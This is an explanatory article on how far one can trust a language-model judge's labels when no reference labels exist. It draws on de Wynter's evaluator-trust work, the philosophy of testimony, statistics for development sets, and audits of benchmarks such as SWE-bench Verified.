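# Assuming an evaluator knows the correct labels and having evidence that it does

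## Evaluators, labels and references

Labelling data means giving each item in a collection one answer from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam for an email, a breed for a photograph of a dog, or acceptable or unacceptable for a chatbot's reply. Developers of machine-learning systems use labels first to train a system and later to check what it has learned. The person or program that assigns the labels is the evaluator, which many authors call a "labeller" or "judge". Evaluators used to be mostly people, but increasingly they are language models, which work faster and usually cost less. Whether a person or a model produced the labels, anyone who uses them needs some reason to think they are right.

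### True labels and the evaluator's labels

De Wynter (2025), in *Labelling Data with Unknown References*, sets the problem up in the manner of learning theory. Let *X* be the set of items and *Y* the set of possible labels, often just 0 and 1. He assumes that there is a map *f* from *X* to *Y* that gives every item its true label. The values of *f* are the ground truth. Nobody has to be able to write *f* down or compute it; the assumption is only that it exists. The evaluator is a second map, *E*, also from *X* to *Y*, and this one somebody can actually run. Its accuracy on *n* items is the share on which the two maps agree:

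accuracy = (number of items *x* for which *E*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / *n*

The error rate is one minus the accuracy. If *E* matches *f* on 450 of 500 items, its accuracy is 90% and its error rate is 10%.

A single accuracy figure can make an evaluator look better than it is. If 80% of a chatbot's replies are acceptable, a program that labels every reply "acceptable" is 80% accurate but never catches a bad one. For this reason Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, holds that a prospective user needs the false positive and false negative rates, which here are the share of bad replies that the evaluator accepts and the share of good ones that it rejects. Talwar also allows for items with no single true label by letting the true map return probabilities. If seven in ten West Frisian speakers would accept a reply, "the correct label" means little until someone decides whose judgment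 counts. De Wynter's version gives each item one true label, which keeps the mathematics simple but suits some tasks better than others.

The ground truth is seldom available, so people use references, which are labels they treat as correct. The *ground truth* entry in the glossary of a textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms*, lists human labelling, sensor data and, in some cases, simulation as the usual sources. A development set is a set of items with references, held aside to test or tune an evaluator. References can be wrong, because annotators tire and sensors drift. Comparing an evaluator's labels with references therefore measures agreement with those references, and it measures accuracy only to the extent that they match *f*. De Wynter accepts this about his own study, which used references from human annotators, and describes the comparison as measuring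 whether a model could label the way a human would.

### Language models as evaluators

A short program can check a multiple-choice answer or a number, but not an essay, a summary or a piece of advice. Because human evaluators are slow and expensive, developers often use a large language model (LLM) instead, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. The developer writes a prompt that contains instructions, the standard to apply, the item and a format for the answer, and the model returns a label. In de Wynter's version, the model receives a user's question and a chatbot's response, checks the response against a list of criteria, and gives a final score of 1 or 0. When the output did not fit the required format, he queried the model again, up to five times, and after that entered a zero. A label in such a pipeline can therefore be a default value rather than a judgement of the item.

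The evaluator *E* in these cases is the model together with its prompt. De Wynter treats one model with two prompts as two different functions. In *The No-Data Algorithm*, a plain-language note from July 2025, he points out that his method establishes trust in a prompt, while trust in the model remains an open problem. Evidence about "GPT-4.1 as a judge" is therefore always evidence about GPT-4.1 with a particular prompt.

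Researchers disagree about how good LLM judges are. De Wynter lists findings that the judges' labels correlate poorly with human ones, that the labels change with the wording of the prompt, and that the judges may seem skilled because they have memorised test material. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on pooling several LLM judges, reports that their performance varies substantially from task to task and that human labels for calibrating them may be unavailable.

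### A chatbot in West Frisian

Suppose a team deploys a chatbot in West Frisian, a language of the northern Netherlands with about half a million speakers. Nobody on the team can read it. The team has a language model judge whether each reply is acceptable. In its first week, the chatbot gives 1,000 replies, and the judge marks 870 of them acceptable.

The situation is adapted from one of de Wynter's experiments, with an important change. De Wynter had references, because he collected 1,015 pairs of prompts and replies, had professionals translate them into West Frisian, and had four native speakers annotate them. The team in the example has none, and it would not find many ready-made, because a taxonomy that de Wynter cites puts West Frisian in a class of languages with "virtually no labelled data to use".

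The team does have a rubric, which is the list of yes-or-no criteria by which a reply earns its mark. De Wynter's rubric for this task has six, here in paraphrase:

- The reply is in West Frisian.
- It makes sense and fits the culture, for example in its units of measurement, and it explains itself where the user asked for code or posed a multiple-choice question.
- It is correct, and any code in it is free of syntax errors.
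- Its grammar and spelling are good.
- It does not break off before the end.
- It follows the user's instructions exactly and completely, even if the answer is wrong, and does not refuse.

Checking a reply against the rubric gives a string of six bits, which a rule called the aggregator turns into one label. De Wynter's aggregator for this task labels a reply acceptable (1) only if all six bits are 1. A reply in fluent Dutch that meets every criterion except the first has the string 011111, so its label is 0. Under a majority vote, its label would be 1. This example is realistic because GPT-4o, the chatbot in de Wynter's study, often answered in Dutch.

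De Wynter writes *C* for the rubric and σ for the aggregator, and assumes that *f* = σ*C*, meaning that an item's true label is whatever the aggregator produces from the rubric's answers. He considers this a mild assumption because an item must have some reason for its label. For the team, though, it means that "acceptable" has a true value for each reply only relative to a rubric and an aggregator, and that where the rubric is vague, the true value is vague too. De Wynter's own rubric is unintentionally ambiguous because it asks both that the reply be correct and that it follow instructions "even if its answer is wrong". Two conscientious annotators could disagree about a complete but mistaken reply.

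### Two reasons to believe the marks, and de Wynter's objection

The team could have two reasons to believe that the 870 replies are acceptable. One is that somebody tested the judge on replies with references, counted the matches, and got a good score. The other is an assumption that the judge can tell a good West Frisian reply from a bad one, because it is a capable model, was trained on an enormous amount of text, and does well at other tasks.

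Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, argues that a team without reference labels can't rely on either of the usual ways to establish trust in an evaluator. He posted the paper on 3 June 2025 as "Labelling Data with Unknown References" and renamed it "Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators" after the third version of 2 September 2025. In the abstract, he writes that an evaluator is trustworthy when there is some agreed-upon way to measure its performance as a labeller. People establish this either by testing the evaluator or by assuming that it somehow knows how to label the data. Without references, testing lacks the data it requires, and the alternative is "an assumption, not evidence".

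The July note describes the same two routes more bluntly, saying that statistics will not work without data and that faith "is not science". It adds a third route, formal proof. De Wynter offers his No-Data Algorithm, in which a verifier repeatedly challenges the evaluator, as a way to supply that proof.

De Wynter's claim covers cases where references do not exist, because the problem is too unusual or annotation is too expensive, and cases where there are too few to support a statistical conclusion. This condition is easy to lose when the claim is quoted. He does not object to testing where references exist. His examples are market research, medicine and low-resource languages. He also mentions contamination, the leakage of public test items into a model's training data, which can spoil references that do exist.

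The objection concerns the team's evidence that its judge is good. It would still hold if the judge were excellent, so it doesn't imply that the judge is bad.

In de Wynter's setup, the evaluator has the rubric and claims to know how the answers combine into a label, and so to know *f*. Guessing a label correctly does not count as knowing it. He excludes evaluators that guess correctly but cannot justify the guess, because guessing is no basis for trust when there are no references to check it against.

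The second answer, "it knows", is seldom stated outright and is more often assumed in a calculation. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that the common practice of using LLM judges without any gold-standard scores accounts for sampling variability but ignores uncertainty about the judge's quality, which is justified if the judges are perfectly accurate. The team's judge marked 870 of 1,000 replies "acceptable", which gives a textbook 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 89%. This interval estimates how often the judge would mark replies acceptable if it saw many more of them. Reading it as the share of the chatbot's replies that are acceptable requires assuming that the judge makes no errors or that its errors cancel out, and nothing in the calculation supports that assumption.

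### Accuracy, evidence and reliance

"We trust the judge" can mean that the judge is accurate, that there is evidence of its accuracy, or that people act on its marks. De Wynter's definition of "trustworthy" concerns the second meaning. Taken literally, it would include an evaluator that someone had measured properly and found very inaccurate, but he clearly means that the measurement should also come out well. Much confusion about LLM judges comes from mixing up these three meanings. The West Frisian team's case, with some numbers, can show how they differ.

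Accuracy is a relation between *E* and *f*, and it has a value whether or not anyone knows it. When de Wynter compared GPT-4.1's marks with those of his native speakers, the two agreed on 76.3% of entries. Suppose the team uses the same model and prompt, and the judge's accuracy on the team's replies happens to be 76%. Then 240 of the 1,000 marks are wrong. If all the errors are bad replies that the judge passed, only 630 replies are acceptable. If the judge instead wrongly rejected all 130 replies it turned down, the other 110 errors are bad replies that it passed, and 890 are acceptable. The true share is therefore between 63% and 89%, a far wider range than the confidence interval.

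The team cannot do this calculation because it has no figure for its own judge like De Wynter's 76%, which he based on a comparison with human labels. Borrowing his result would be better than nothing, but the team would need grounds for thinking that its customers' questions resemble his prompts, which came from public collections of instructions, exam questions, coding problems and chat logs, and that its chatbot goes wrong in the same ways as his did. Without some such link, a team whose judge is right 76% of the time and a team whose judge is right 55% of the time could have the same 870 marks and the same grounds for confidence in them.

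The team relies on the judge if it acts on the judge's marks by leaving the chatbot running and not hiring a West Frisian speaker. Doing so without much evidence may be sensible when the stakes are low, say for a chatbot that recommends cycling routes, but reckless for one that answers questions about medicines. The popularity of LLM judging is hardly a reason to rely on it, since De Wynter describes the practice as ubiquitous and the research community as divided over its reliability.

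Good evidence that a judge knows the correct labels does not settle how far to rely on it. De Wynter leaves the threshold to the user even when his algorithm returns a favourable result, and he warns against over-relying on that result, especially where the rubric is ill-posed. For example, suppose a customer asks the chatbot for something dangerous. A fluent, correct and complete reply in West Frisian meets all six criteria, while a polite refusal fails the sixth. A judge that applied this rubric with perfect accuracy would pass the dangerous reply and reject the refusal.

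## What counts as evidence that an evaluator knows the labels

The West Frisian team has 1,000 marks and no references, and it wants to find out whether its judge knows the right ones. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when a rival is true. The likelihood ratio gives the size of the difference:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if *E* knows the labels) / P(observation, if the rival is true)

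To update on an observation, the team multiplies the odds that *E* knows the labels by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, even if the observation looks impressive.

### Three ways of not knowing

An evaluator that doesn't know the labels may be guessing, giving whatever label the prompt seems to suggest (for instance, "acceptable" when the prompt describes the chatbot as the team's own product), or consistently applying a wrong rule. The same observation can have a different likelihood ratio when knowing the labels is compared with each of these alternatives.

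One sample criterion in de Wynter's July note is whether a string contains an even number of zeros. Suppose an evaluator counts the ones by mistake. In a string of even length, the number of zeros is even exactly when the number of ones is, so the evaluator gets every such string right. It gets every string of odd length wrong. A tester who used only eight-character strings could soon rule out guessing, because a guesser would be right on about half of them, but would have no evidence about whether the evaluator counts zeros or ones, since both rules give the same answers on those strings.

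The West Frisian judge raises the same difficulty. If it gives a reply the same mark twice, that is some evidence that it isn't marking at random, but not that it can tell Dutch from West Frisian, because a judge that confuses them will repeat its mistake. The team could also rewrite the prompt to suggest that the replies are probably bad. If the marks then fell sharply, the team would have reason to think that they depend more on the prompt than on the replies, but steady marks would still be compatible with a consistent mistake. So it makes little sense to say that there is "evidence that the judge knows" without saying which alternative explanation the evidence counts against.

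### Claims and checks

If an evaluator has a 95% chance of claiming to know the labels whether or not it knows them, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the claim is worthless as evidence. De Wynter deliberately set up this situation by giving a decision tree and a language model (o3-mini) one problem that they knew and another that they only claimed to know. The claim alone could not distinguish the two cases.

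A check is different if an ignorant evaluator often fails it. Suppose an evaluator that knows the labels always passes and an ignorant one passes half the time. Each pass then has a ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the ratios of independent passes multiply. If the team starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance that the judge knows the labels (odds of 1 to 4), its confidence grows like this:

| Passes in a row | Combined ratio | Probability that *E* knows |
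|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 8 | 67% |
| 5 | 32 | 89% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.6% |

The last row depends on assumptions that may well be false, including that an evaluator that knows the labels passes every check. If such an evaluator instead fails one check in ten, each pass has a ratio of 1.8, and ten passes raise the probability that it knows the labels from 20% to 98.9%. Nine passes and one failure raise it to about 91%, whereas under the original assumption a single failure would have proved that the evaluator didn't know the labels.

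The figure of one half matters more. If the check only compares the evaluator's marks with the truth, a program that calls every reply "acceptable" and is right 80% of the time will pass 80% of the time. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 in favor of an evaluator that knows the labels over that program, and ten passes raise the probability that the evaluator knows them to 70%.

Multiplying the ratios also requires the passes to be independent given whether the evaluator knows the labels. If it doesn't know them, passing one check must not make it more likely to pass the next, and the same must hold if it does. The passes may still look related to someone who is unsure whether the evaluator knows the labels, because each pass raises the probability that it does, and so makes further passes more likely. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, draws the same distinction for human opinions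 and shows that a second expert's opinion adds nothing if that expert would echo the first equally often whether the first was right or wrong.

Suppose one ignorant evaluator in ten has a shortcut that passes every check of this kind, while the other nine guess. An ignorant evaluator then has a just over 10% chance of passing ten checks, compared with about 0.1% under independent guessing. The combined ratio drops from 1,024 to about 9.9, and the team's confidence reaches 71%. More checks of the same kind hardly help, since the ratio can never exceed 10. The team would do better to devise a check on which the shortcut fails, such as an odd-length string for the evaluator that counts ones.

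### Luck and familiar items

An evaluator can give the correct labels by luck, without knowing them. This is common on yes-or-no questions, and more likely when people try many evaluators and keep the best. If a team tries 50 prompts on five yes-or-no items and every answer is a coin flip, there is an 80% chance that at least one prompt gets all five right.

Goldman observes that luck rarely explains a correct answer to an open question. A doctor who finds the right medicine among tens of thousands, or an engineer who finds a series of steps that lands a spacecraft on the moon, has almost certainly not guessed. A blind guess among *k* equally likely answers succeeds with probability 1/*k*, so a correct answer has a ratio of *k*. A final mark of 0 or 1 can therefore provide only weak evidence. The six separate answers behind it form one of 64 possible strings, and matching the whole string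 by luck would be harder, though a guesser could have a better than 1 in 64 chance because some strings are far more common than others.

An evaluator can get a perfect score without knowing the labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin tells him. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn's belief is true, but some philosophers deny that he knows it, because he would have believed Kevin despite massive evidence that Kevin was lying. Similarly, a judge that passes everything scores 100% in a week when every reply happens to be good, but it would have given the same marks if half the replies had been gibberish.

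An evaluator may also be accurate only on familiar items. It could have stored the answers for all 2,046 strings of zeros and ones up to ten characters long. It would label all of those correctly but could not label longer ones, and no number of tests on short strings could distinguish it from an evaluator that counts. Goldman's definition of an expert excludes this case because it requires both a large stock of true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions. The stored list would work just as well for someone who only needed labels for short strings, but the West Frisian team needs an evaluator with that skill because it needs marks for replies that nobody has seen before.

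The evaluator may not need to know anything in the full philosophical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution and teaches them accurately without believing them. Some philosophers hold that her pupils can learn from her that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't know it herself. If they are right, the team needs evidence that the evaluator's marks depend on the features that make a reply acceptable, and that this would remain true for new replies. The team doesn't need to decide whether a language model has beliefs.

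### The dispute over testimony

Philosophers have long argued about whether a listener needs such evidence before believing a speaker. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that a listener does. He held that people believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and that nobody can see a connection between testimony and reality before having that experience. If experience had not shown that people have tolerable memories, tend to tell the truth and feel shame when caught lying, he wrote, "we should never repose the least confidence in human testimony". His reasons for suspecting a witness included a personal stake in the matter, hesitation and overly violent insistence.

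Thomas Reid, in *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), regarded trust as an instinct, like the expectation that nature will continue as before, which children have as soon as they know that fire burns. Diller (2010), in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*, quotes the passage in which Reid pairs this instinct with a natural tendency to tell the truth. Reid claims that even the greatest liars speak truth a hundred times for each lie. He describes the disposition to believe as "unlimited in children, until they meet with instances of deceit and falsehood". This is hard to explain on Hume's view that trust is a habit learned from experience, because such a habit ought to be weakest in small children.

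C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book revived the subject, argued that Hume's demand cannot be met. To confirm what Alice said, I may need Bill's word, and to trust Bill I may need Carly's. Eventually I either come back to Alice or need yet another person's word. People also lack the time to verify more than a small part of what they have been told about history, medicine or biology. Tyler Burge went further in 1993. According to Goldman, he holds that a person may accept any intelligible statement presented as true unless there are stronger reasons against it, and that this entitlement does not rest on experience.

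Hume's successors usually require only that the listener have some reason to think this speaker reliable on this occasion. Their opponents reply that a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer while knowing next to nothing about the stranger. Critics of default trust say it permits gullibility. In one of their cases, reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, aliens drop a notebook containing a report, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no reason either to doubt the report or to believe it. The critics think believing it would be irrational, and if they are right, the absence of reasons for doubt is not enough to justify belief.

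### Default trust in a language model

A language model's mark resembles both the stranger's directions and the notebook in some ways. The best argument for treating it like the directions is that the model learned from text written by people. If people mostly tell the truth, the model may have learned many true things from them. A team that refuses to rely on anything it hasn't verified also faces Coady's problem, since it relies on dictionaries, translators and its own engineers.

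The best reply is that this defence no longer relies on default trust. Its conclusion that the model's output is probably true rests on facts about how the model was made, which is the kind of reason Hume asked for. The inference is also weaker for marks than for common facts. Many people have written that West Frisian is spoken in the Netherlands, but nobody has written about whether reply number 412 is grammatical, so the model can't have learned the answer from a truthful author.

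Reid's own grounds don't transfer easily either. They concern human nature, and he contrasts human speech, which can contain lies, with natural signs, which mislead people only when people misread them. If a mark is more like an instrument reading than testimony, the danger is misreading it. Reid's example is a child who runs away from the surgeon who inoculated him, because he connects the pain with the surgeon instead of the needle. A team might likewise connect high marks with good West Frisian when they are actually associated with length or politeness.

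Even if the team started out entitled to believe its judge, it could easily lose that entitlement. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The descriptions seem worth believing until the listener looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Learning that the model had seen almost no West Frisian in training would undermine the West Frisian team's entitlement in much the same way. The published findings that LLM judges vary with the task and the prompt's wording are a weaker reason for doubt, since they concern other judges and other tasks.

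Default trust also doesn't give the team an error rate, which is what it most needs. Even if the team has a right to believe each of the 870 favourable marks individually, it still has no estimate of how many are wrong. If a second judge rejects a reply that the first one passed, the team may have a default right to believe either judge, but it can't believe both. Goldman makes this point about conflicting experts and concludes that default principles are "of no help whatever" in such cases.

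One can treat much of the dispute as a disagreement about the starting odds, although Burge's entitlement is not itself a probability. A suspicious team that starts out 1% confident that the judge knows the labels reaches 91% after ten independent passes of the half-chance check, and a trusting team that starts at 50% reaches 99.9%. Good checks bring the two teams close together. Without checks, each team's confidence in the judge reflects only its initial attitude to judges.

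### How a novice can choose between experts

Plato already asks in the *Charmides* whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman's version has a novice facing two experts who disagree about a question that the novice can't judge. Reliance on experts had been called "blind" by the philosopher John Hardwig, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman answers that a novice may lack those reasons and still have others for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. He lists five places to look for them:

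- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

An expert's arguments give a novice limited evidence of expertise, because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. A novice can still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, and may infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into quick and smooth delivery, which skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce without expertise. This warning applies especially to language models, which can produce fluent explanations for wrong marks.

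Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they aren't all repeating the same source. An expert's interests are often easier to discover than whether the experts share a source. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice who knew of this gap would have reason to discount a favourable report funded by a company, though the gap doesn't prove bias, since companies may choose to fund research on their more promising drugs.

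Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Scoring an expert's past answers seems to require already knowing the right ones, which would be circular, but Goldman argues that a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. Almost nobody in 2000 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Likewise, a person who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether a repair worked. An expert who repeatedly gets such questions right in advance must have some means of finding the answers that the novice doesn't have.

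The West Frisian team can use this method for part of its rubric. It can run a reply's code to check whether the syntax is valid, and it can tell that a reply was cut off if it stops in the middle of a word. If the judge predicts these results well, it has a track record on those criteria. The team can't check the judge's grammar labels until a West Frisian speaker reads the replies, and a good record on code is weak evidence about grammar because a model could easily have one skill without the other.

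Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. A juror can't collect the expert witnesses' track records, and novices can misapply every one of his tests, since it often takes some expertise to recognise a real rebuttal or a relevant credential. His problem is also easier than the team's in one respect, because he asks only which of two experts deserves more credence. Answering that would let the team pick the better of two judges, but the team still wouldn't know whether either was good enough to use.

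### Who vouches for the judge

The team could ask a second language model whether the first one marks well. The team would then need a reason to trust the second model, and adding a third would only postpone the question. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, calls this the problem of "infinite monitoring chains". It is Coady's problem about Alice, Bill and Carly, with evaluators in place of neighbours. Replacing the models with human annotators doesn't remove it, because the team would need a reason to trust them too.

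Default trust ends the chain by accepting somebody without further evidence. Goldman ends it with experts whose predictions a novice has seen come true. Those experts can train and vouch for others, so one verified track record can support trust in many people who have none. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that the task often gets simpler further along the chain. Writing a good essay is hard, but a judge comparing two essays only has to answer "the first", "the second" or "tie", and those answers are easier to evaluate than the essays. When two judges disagree about an item, we can tell without any outside authority that at least one is wrong, but not whether either is right.

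A chain of endorsements adds very little evidence if it never ends in a check whose result the team can see for itself. In a simple model, each judge independently has a 20% chance of knowing the labels. A judge that knows them endorses only others that do, and an ignorant judge endorses everyone. If a second judge endorses the team's judge, the probability that the team's judge knows the labels rises from 20% to 23.8%. If a third judge endorses the second, it rises to 24.7%, and it stays below 25% however many judges join the chain. If the team instead saw its judge pass one check that a judge who knows the labels always passes and an ignorant judge passes half the time, the probability would rise from 20% to 33%.

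## Testing an evaluator against a development set

The obvious check is to compare the judge's marks with references. Suppose the West Frisian team pays a native speaker to mark 100 of the chatbot's replies, and the judge's marks match hers on 90. The team would like to conclude that the judge is about 90% accurate on the replies that customers receive. That conclusion needs more than the count of matches:

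- There are enough items for the precision that the team needs.
- The native speaker's marks are correct.
- The 100 replies come from the same population as the replies that the judge will mark later.
- The judge had not seen the answers before the test, and nobody had tuned it on them.
- The native speaker and the judge applied the same rubric and the same aggregator.

A difference in rubric is easy to overlook. If the speaker requires only a majority of the six criteria while the judge requires all of them, the team will count some of the judge's marks as errors even though the judge followed its instructions. A difference in population, or distribution shift, is just as hard to spot in the score. If all 100 replies answer exam questions, the team learns little about a chatbot whose customers mostly ask about bus times.

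### How much a sample can establish

Even with perfect references, 100 replies are only a sample. Statisticians express the resulting uncertainty as an interval. A common choice for proportions is the Wilson interval, which for *m* matches among *n* items has the limits

(*m* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*m*(*n* − *m*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²)

where *z* = 1.96 gives 95% confidence. Over many samples, intervals calculated in this way contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time. For 90 matches among 100 items, the limits are roughly 83% and 94%. The same 90% score supports very different conclusions at other sample sizes:

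| Items | Matches | 95% interval for the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many items. As *n* shrinks to zero, the interval widens to span 0% to 100%, so a team with no reference labels learns nothing from this method about its judge's accuracy.

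The interval for the share of bad replies that the judge catches can also be much wider than the interval for its overall accuracy. If only 13 of the 100 replies are bad and the judge catches 10 of them, the share it catches in general could be from 50% to 92%. A team that worries mainly about bad replies should therefore have the speaker mark more of them, for instance by sampling extra replies that the judge rejected. It should then correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall accuracy.

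The formula assumes that the team tested one judge once. Suppose the team instead writes 50 judge prompts, each 85% accurate with independent errors, and keeps the one that scores best on the 100 replies. That prompt will typically score about 92%, although it is no more accurate than the other 49. It would score around 85% on fresh replies.

### How researchers check their judges

In published research, the human-labelled sample is often small. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared ways of estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answer. They gave five models 539 questions of each of three types and had GPT-5 grade the answers. To check GPT-5, they had one person grade a sample of 50 answers per model and question type by the same guidelines. The person and GPT-5 agreed on 98.0% of answers to questions with a single correct answer, 99.3%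 where several answers were acceptable, and 100% where the question was ambiguous.

Five models should give 250 answers per type, but no whole number of matches out of 250 rounds to 99.3%. 149 out of 150 does, so the check may have covered only three models. Even with only 150 items, full agreement would give a confidence interval of about 97.5% to 100%, which looks like excellent evidence.

The perfect score is weak evidence of GPT-5's skill on ambiguous questions, where it only had to label whether the model had asked for clarification or answered. GPT-5 labelled just 23 of the models' 2,695 responses as requests for clarification. A program that always chose the label "answered" would therefore have matched GPT-5 more than 99% of the time, and a sample the size of Goloburda and colleagues' would contain only about two requests for clarification. Agreement on the other two types is better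 evidence, because a program that always chose "correct" would have matched GPT-5 no more than about 80% of the time. But GPT-5 had the correct answers in its prompt, so the check showed that it could compare answers, not that it knew the correct ones.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, needed labels for a different purpose. They built a detector for citations that do not support the sentence they follow, and trained and tested it on labels from a judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Two people checked 100 of the judge's labels, 50 for each of the two models that had written the citations. The paper reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

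κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two people agreed with each other at a κ of 0.71 and with the judge at an average κ of 0.68. Dassen and colleagues conclude that the judge is a reliable proxy for human judgment. The judge agreed with the two people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, which is a fair reason to use it in place of one of them.

κ does not directly show how many labels are wrong. For the larger of the two models, the judge labeled 465 citations correct and 107 unsupported, and its κ with the human assessors was 0.64. If the assessors accepted citations at the same rate, chance agreement would be about 70% and observed agreement about 89%, so the judge and a person would disagree on about one citation in nine. That would be around 63 disagreements in a set with only 107 unsupported citations. The judge's labels changed by less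 than 1.5% when the researchers varied its temperature, a setting that controls randomness, but a judge that made the same mistakes every time would also pass that check.

### Wrong references

A mismatch between a judge and a reference can be the reference's fault. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy and *e* the share of references that are wrong. In a yes-or-no task, the judge matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then

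observed agreement = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 10% of the reference labels are wrong, a judge that is 95% accurate scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and a perfect judge scores 90%. A better judge still has a higher expected score as long as fewer than half the references are wrong, so independent errors like these lower judges' scores without changing their expected ranking.

Errors that the judge shares with the references make it look better. Let *o* be the observed agreement and *q* the share of items on which both are wrong. The judge is right when it matches a correct reference, which happens on *o* − *q* of the items, and when it contradicts a wrong one, which happens on *e* − *q*. Its accuracy is therefore

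*a* = *o* + *e* − 2*q*

Suppose 10% of the reference labels are wrong. A judge that repeats all of those errors and makes no others scores 100% against the references but is only 90% accurate. A judge that is 97% accurate, with errors independent of those in the references, would score only about 88%, so a team choosing by score would pick the worse judge.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) give a similar case in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that is always right scores 90%. A classifier that is only 80% accurate gets the same score if it repeats every wrong label and contradicts correct labels on another 10% of items. Knowing how often the raters err is not enough to tell the two apart, because the evaluator also needs to know how often the classifier repeats the raters' errors. Researchers have proposed corrections that assume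 independent errors, but Resnick and colleagues think that assumption is generally unsafe, since software may rely on different features from those people use.

A very high score can reveal errors that the judge shares with the references if someone has separately estimated *e*, the references' error rate. If 10% of the references are wrong and the judge matches 97% of all references, it must have repeated the reference's error on at least 7% of the items. The West Frisian team could see such shared errors if its native speaker overlooks Dutch phrases that are common in everyday speech and the judge learned from texts full of the same phrases.

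### Audits of references

References can contain many errors even after experts have checked them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers use to compare coding models. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model's repair counts as correct if it passes tests that the original code failed, without breaking tests that the code already passed. The tests are the reference, so a correct repair that fails them is marked wrong.

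In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected repairs that worked. All 138 had already passed an earlier review, in which OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 candidates and kept 500.

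The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems audited. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500, and the audit did not examine the other 362. It selected problems that a model often failed, which is a sensible way to find tests that reject correct work but tends to miss tests that accept incorrect work, because a problem with lax tests looks solved.

OpenAI also found signs of contamination in the frontier models it tested, which could reproduce original human-written bug fixes from the set. Memorised fixes raise a score and overly strict tests lower it, but these effects may not cancel out. They can also interact. If a test requires an implementation detail missing from the problem description, a model that has seen the original fix is more likely to pass than one that has to work out its own.

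OpenAI recommended that developers use another set, SWE-bench Pro, until the company had something better. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, a later OpenAI audit found serious problems in about 30% of that set's 731 public tasks, again including overly strict tests.

### Correct labels that need no expertise

A development set can have correct labels and still be useless for testing a judge. Suppose the West Frisian team correctly labels 50 replies from a native speaker as good and 50 Dutch replies from a chatbot as bad. West Frisian uses letters such as â and û, which are rare in Dutch, so a program that only checks for circumflexes could score nearly 100%. If the judge also scores 100%, the team cannot tell whether it can judge West Frisian or only detects a few letters.

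Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, call such labels "provenance-inherited", because they follow from how someone produced the item and not from anyone's reading of it. They propose measuring the room that a set leaves for a judge to show its skill:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − agreement of the best surface-only predictor

The surface-only predictors use clues such as length, punctuation and formatting, or try to infer how an item was produced. If one of them matches the labels as often as people do, the validation power is zero, and a judge's high score on the set is no evidence that the judge has the intended skill.

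The result depends on how the judge sees the items. A judge may mark one reply at a time, or it may see two and choose the better. Chen and colleagues tested sets of paired replies that researchers use to validate judges. Guessing would be right on half the pairs, and surface features did better:

| Set | Where the labels come from | Pairs | Accuracy from surface features |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7% |
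| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
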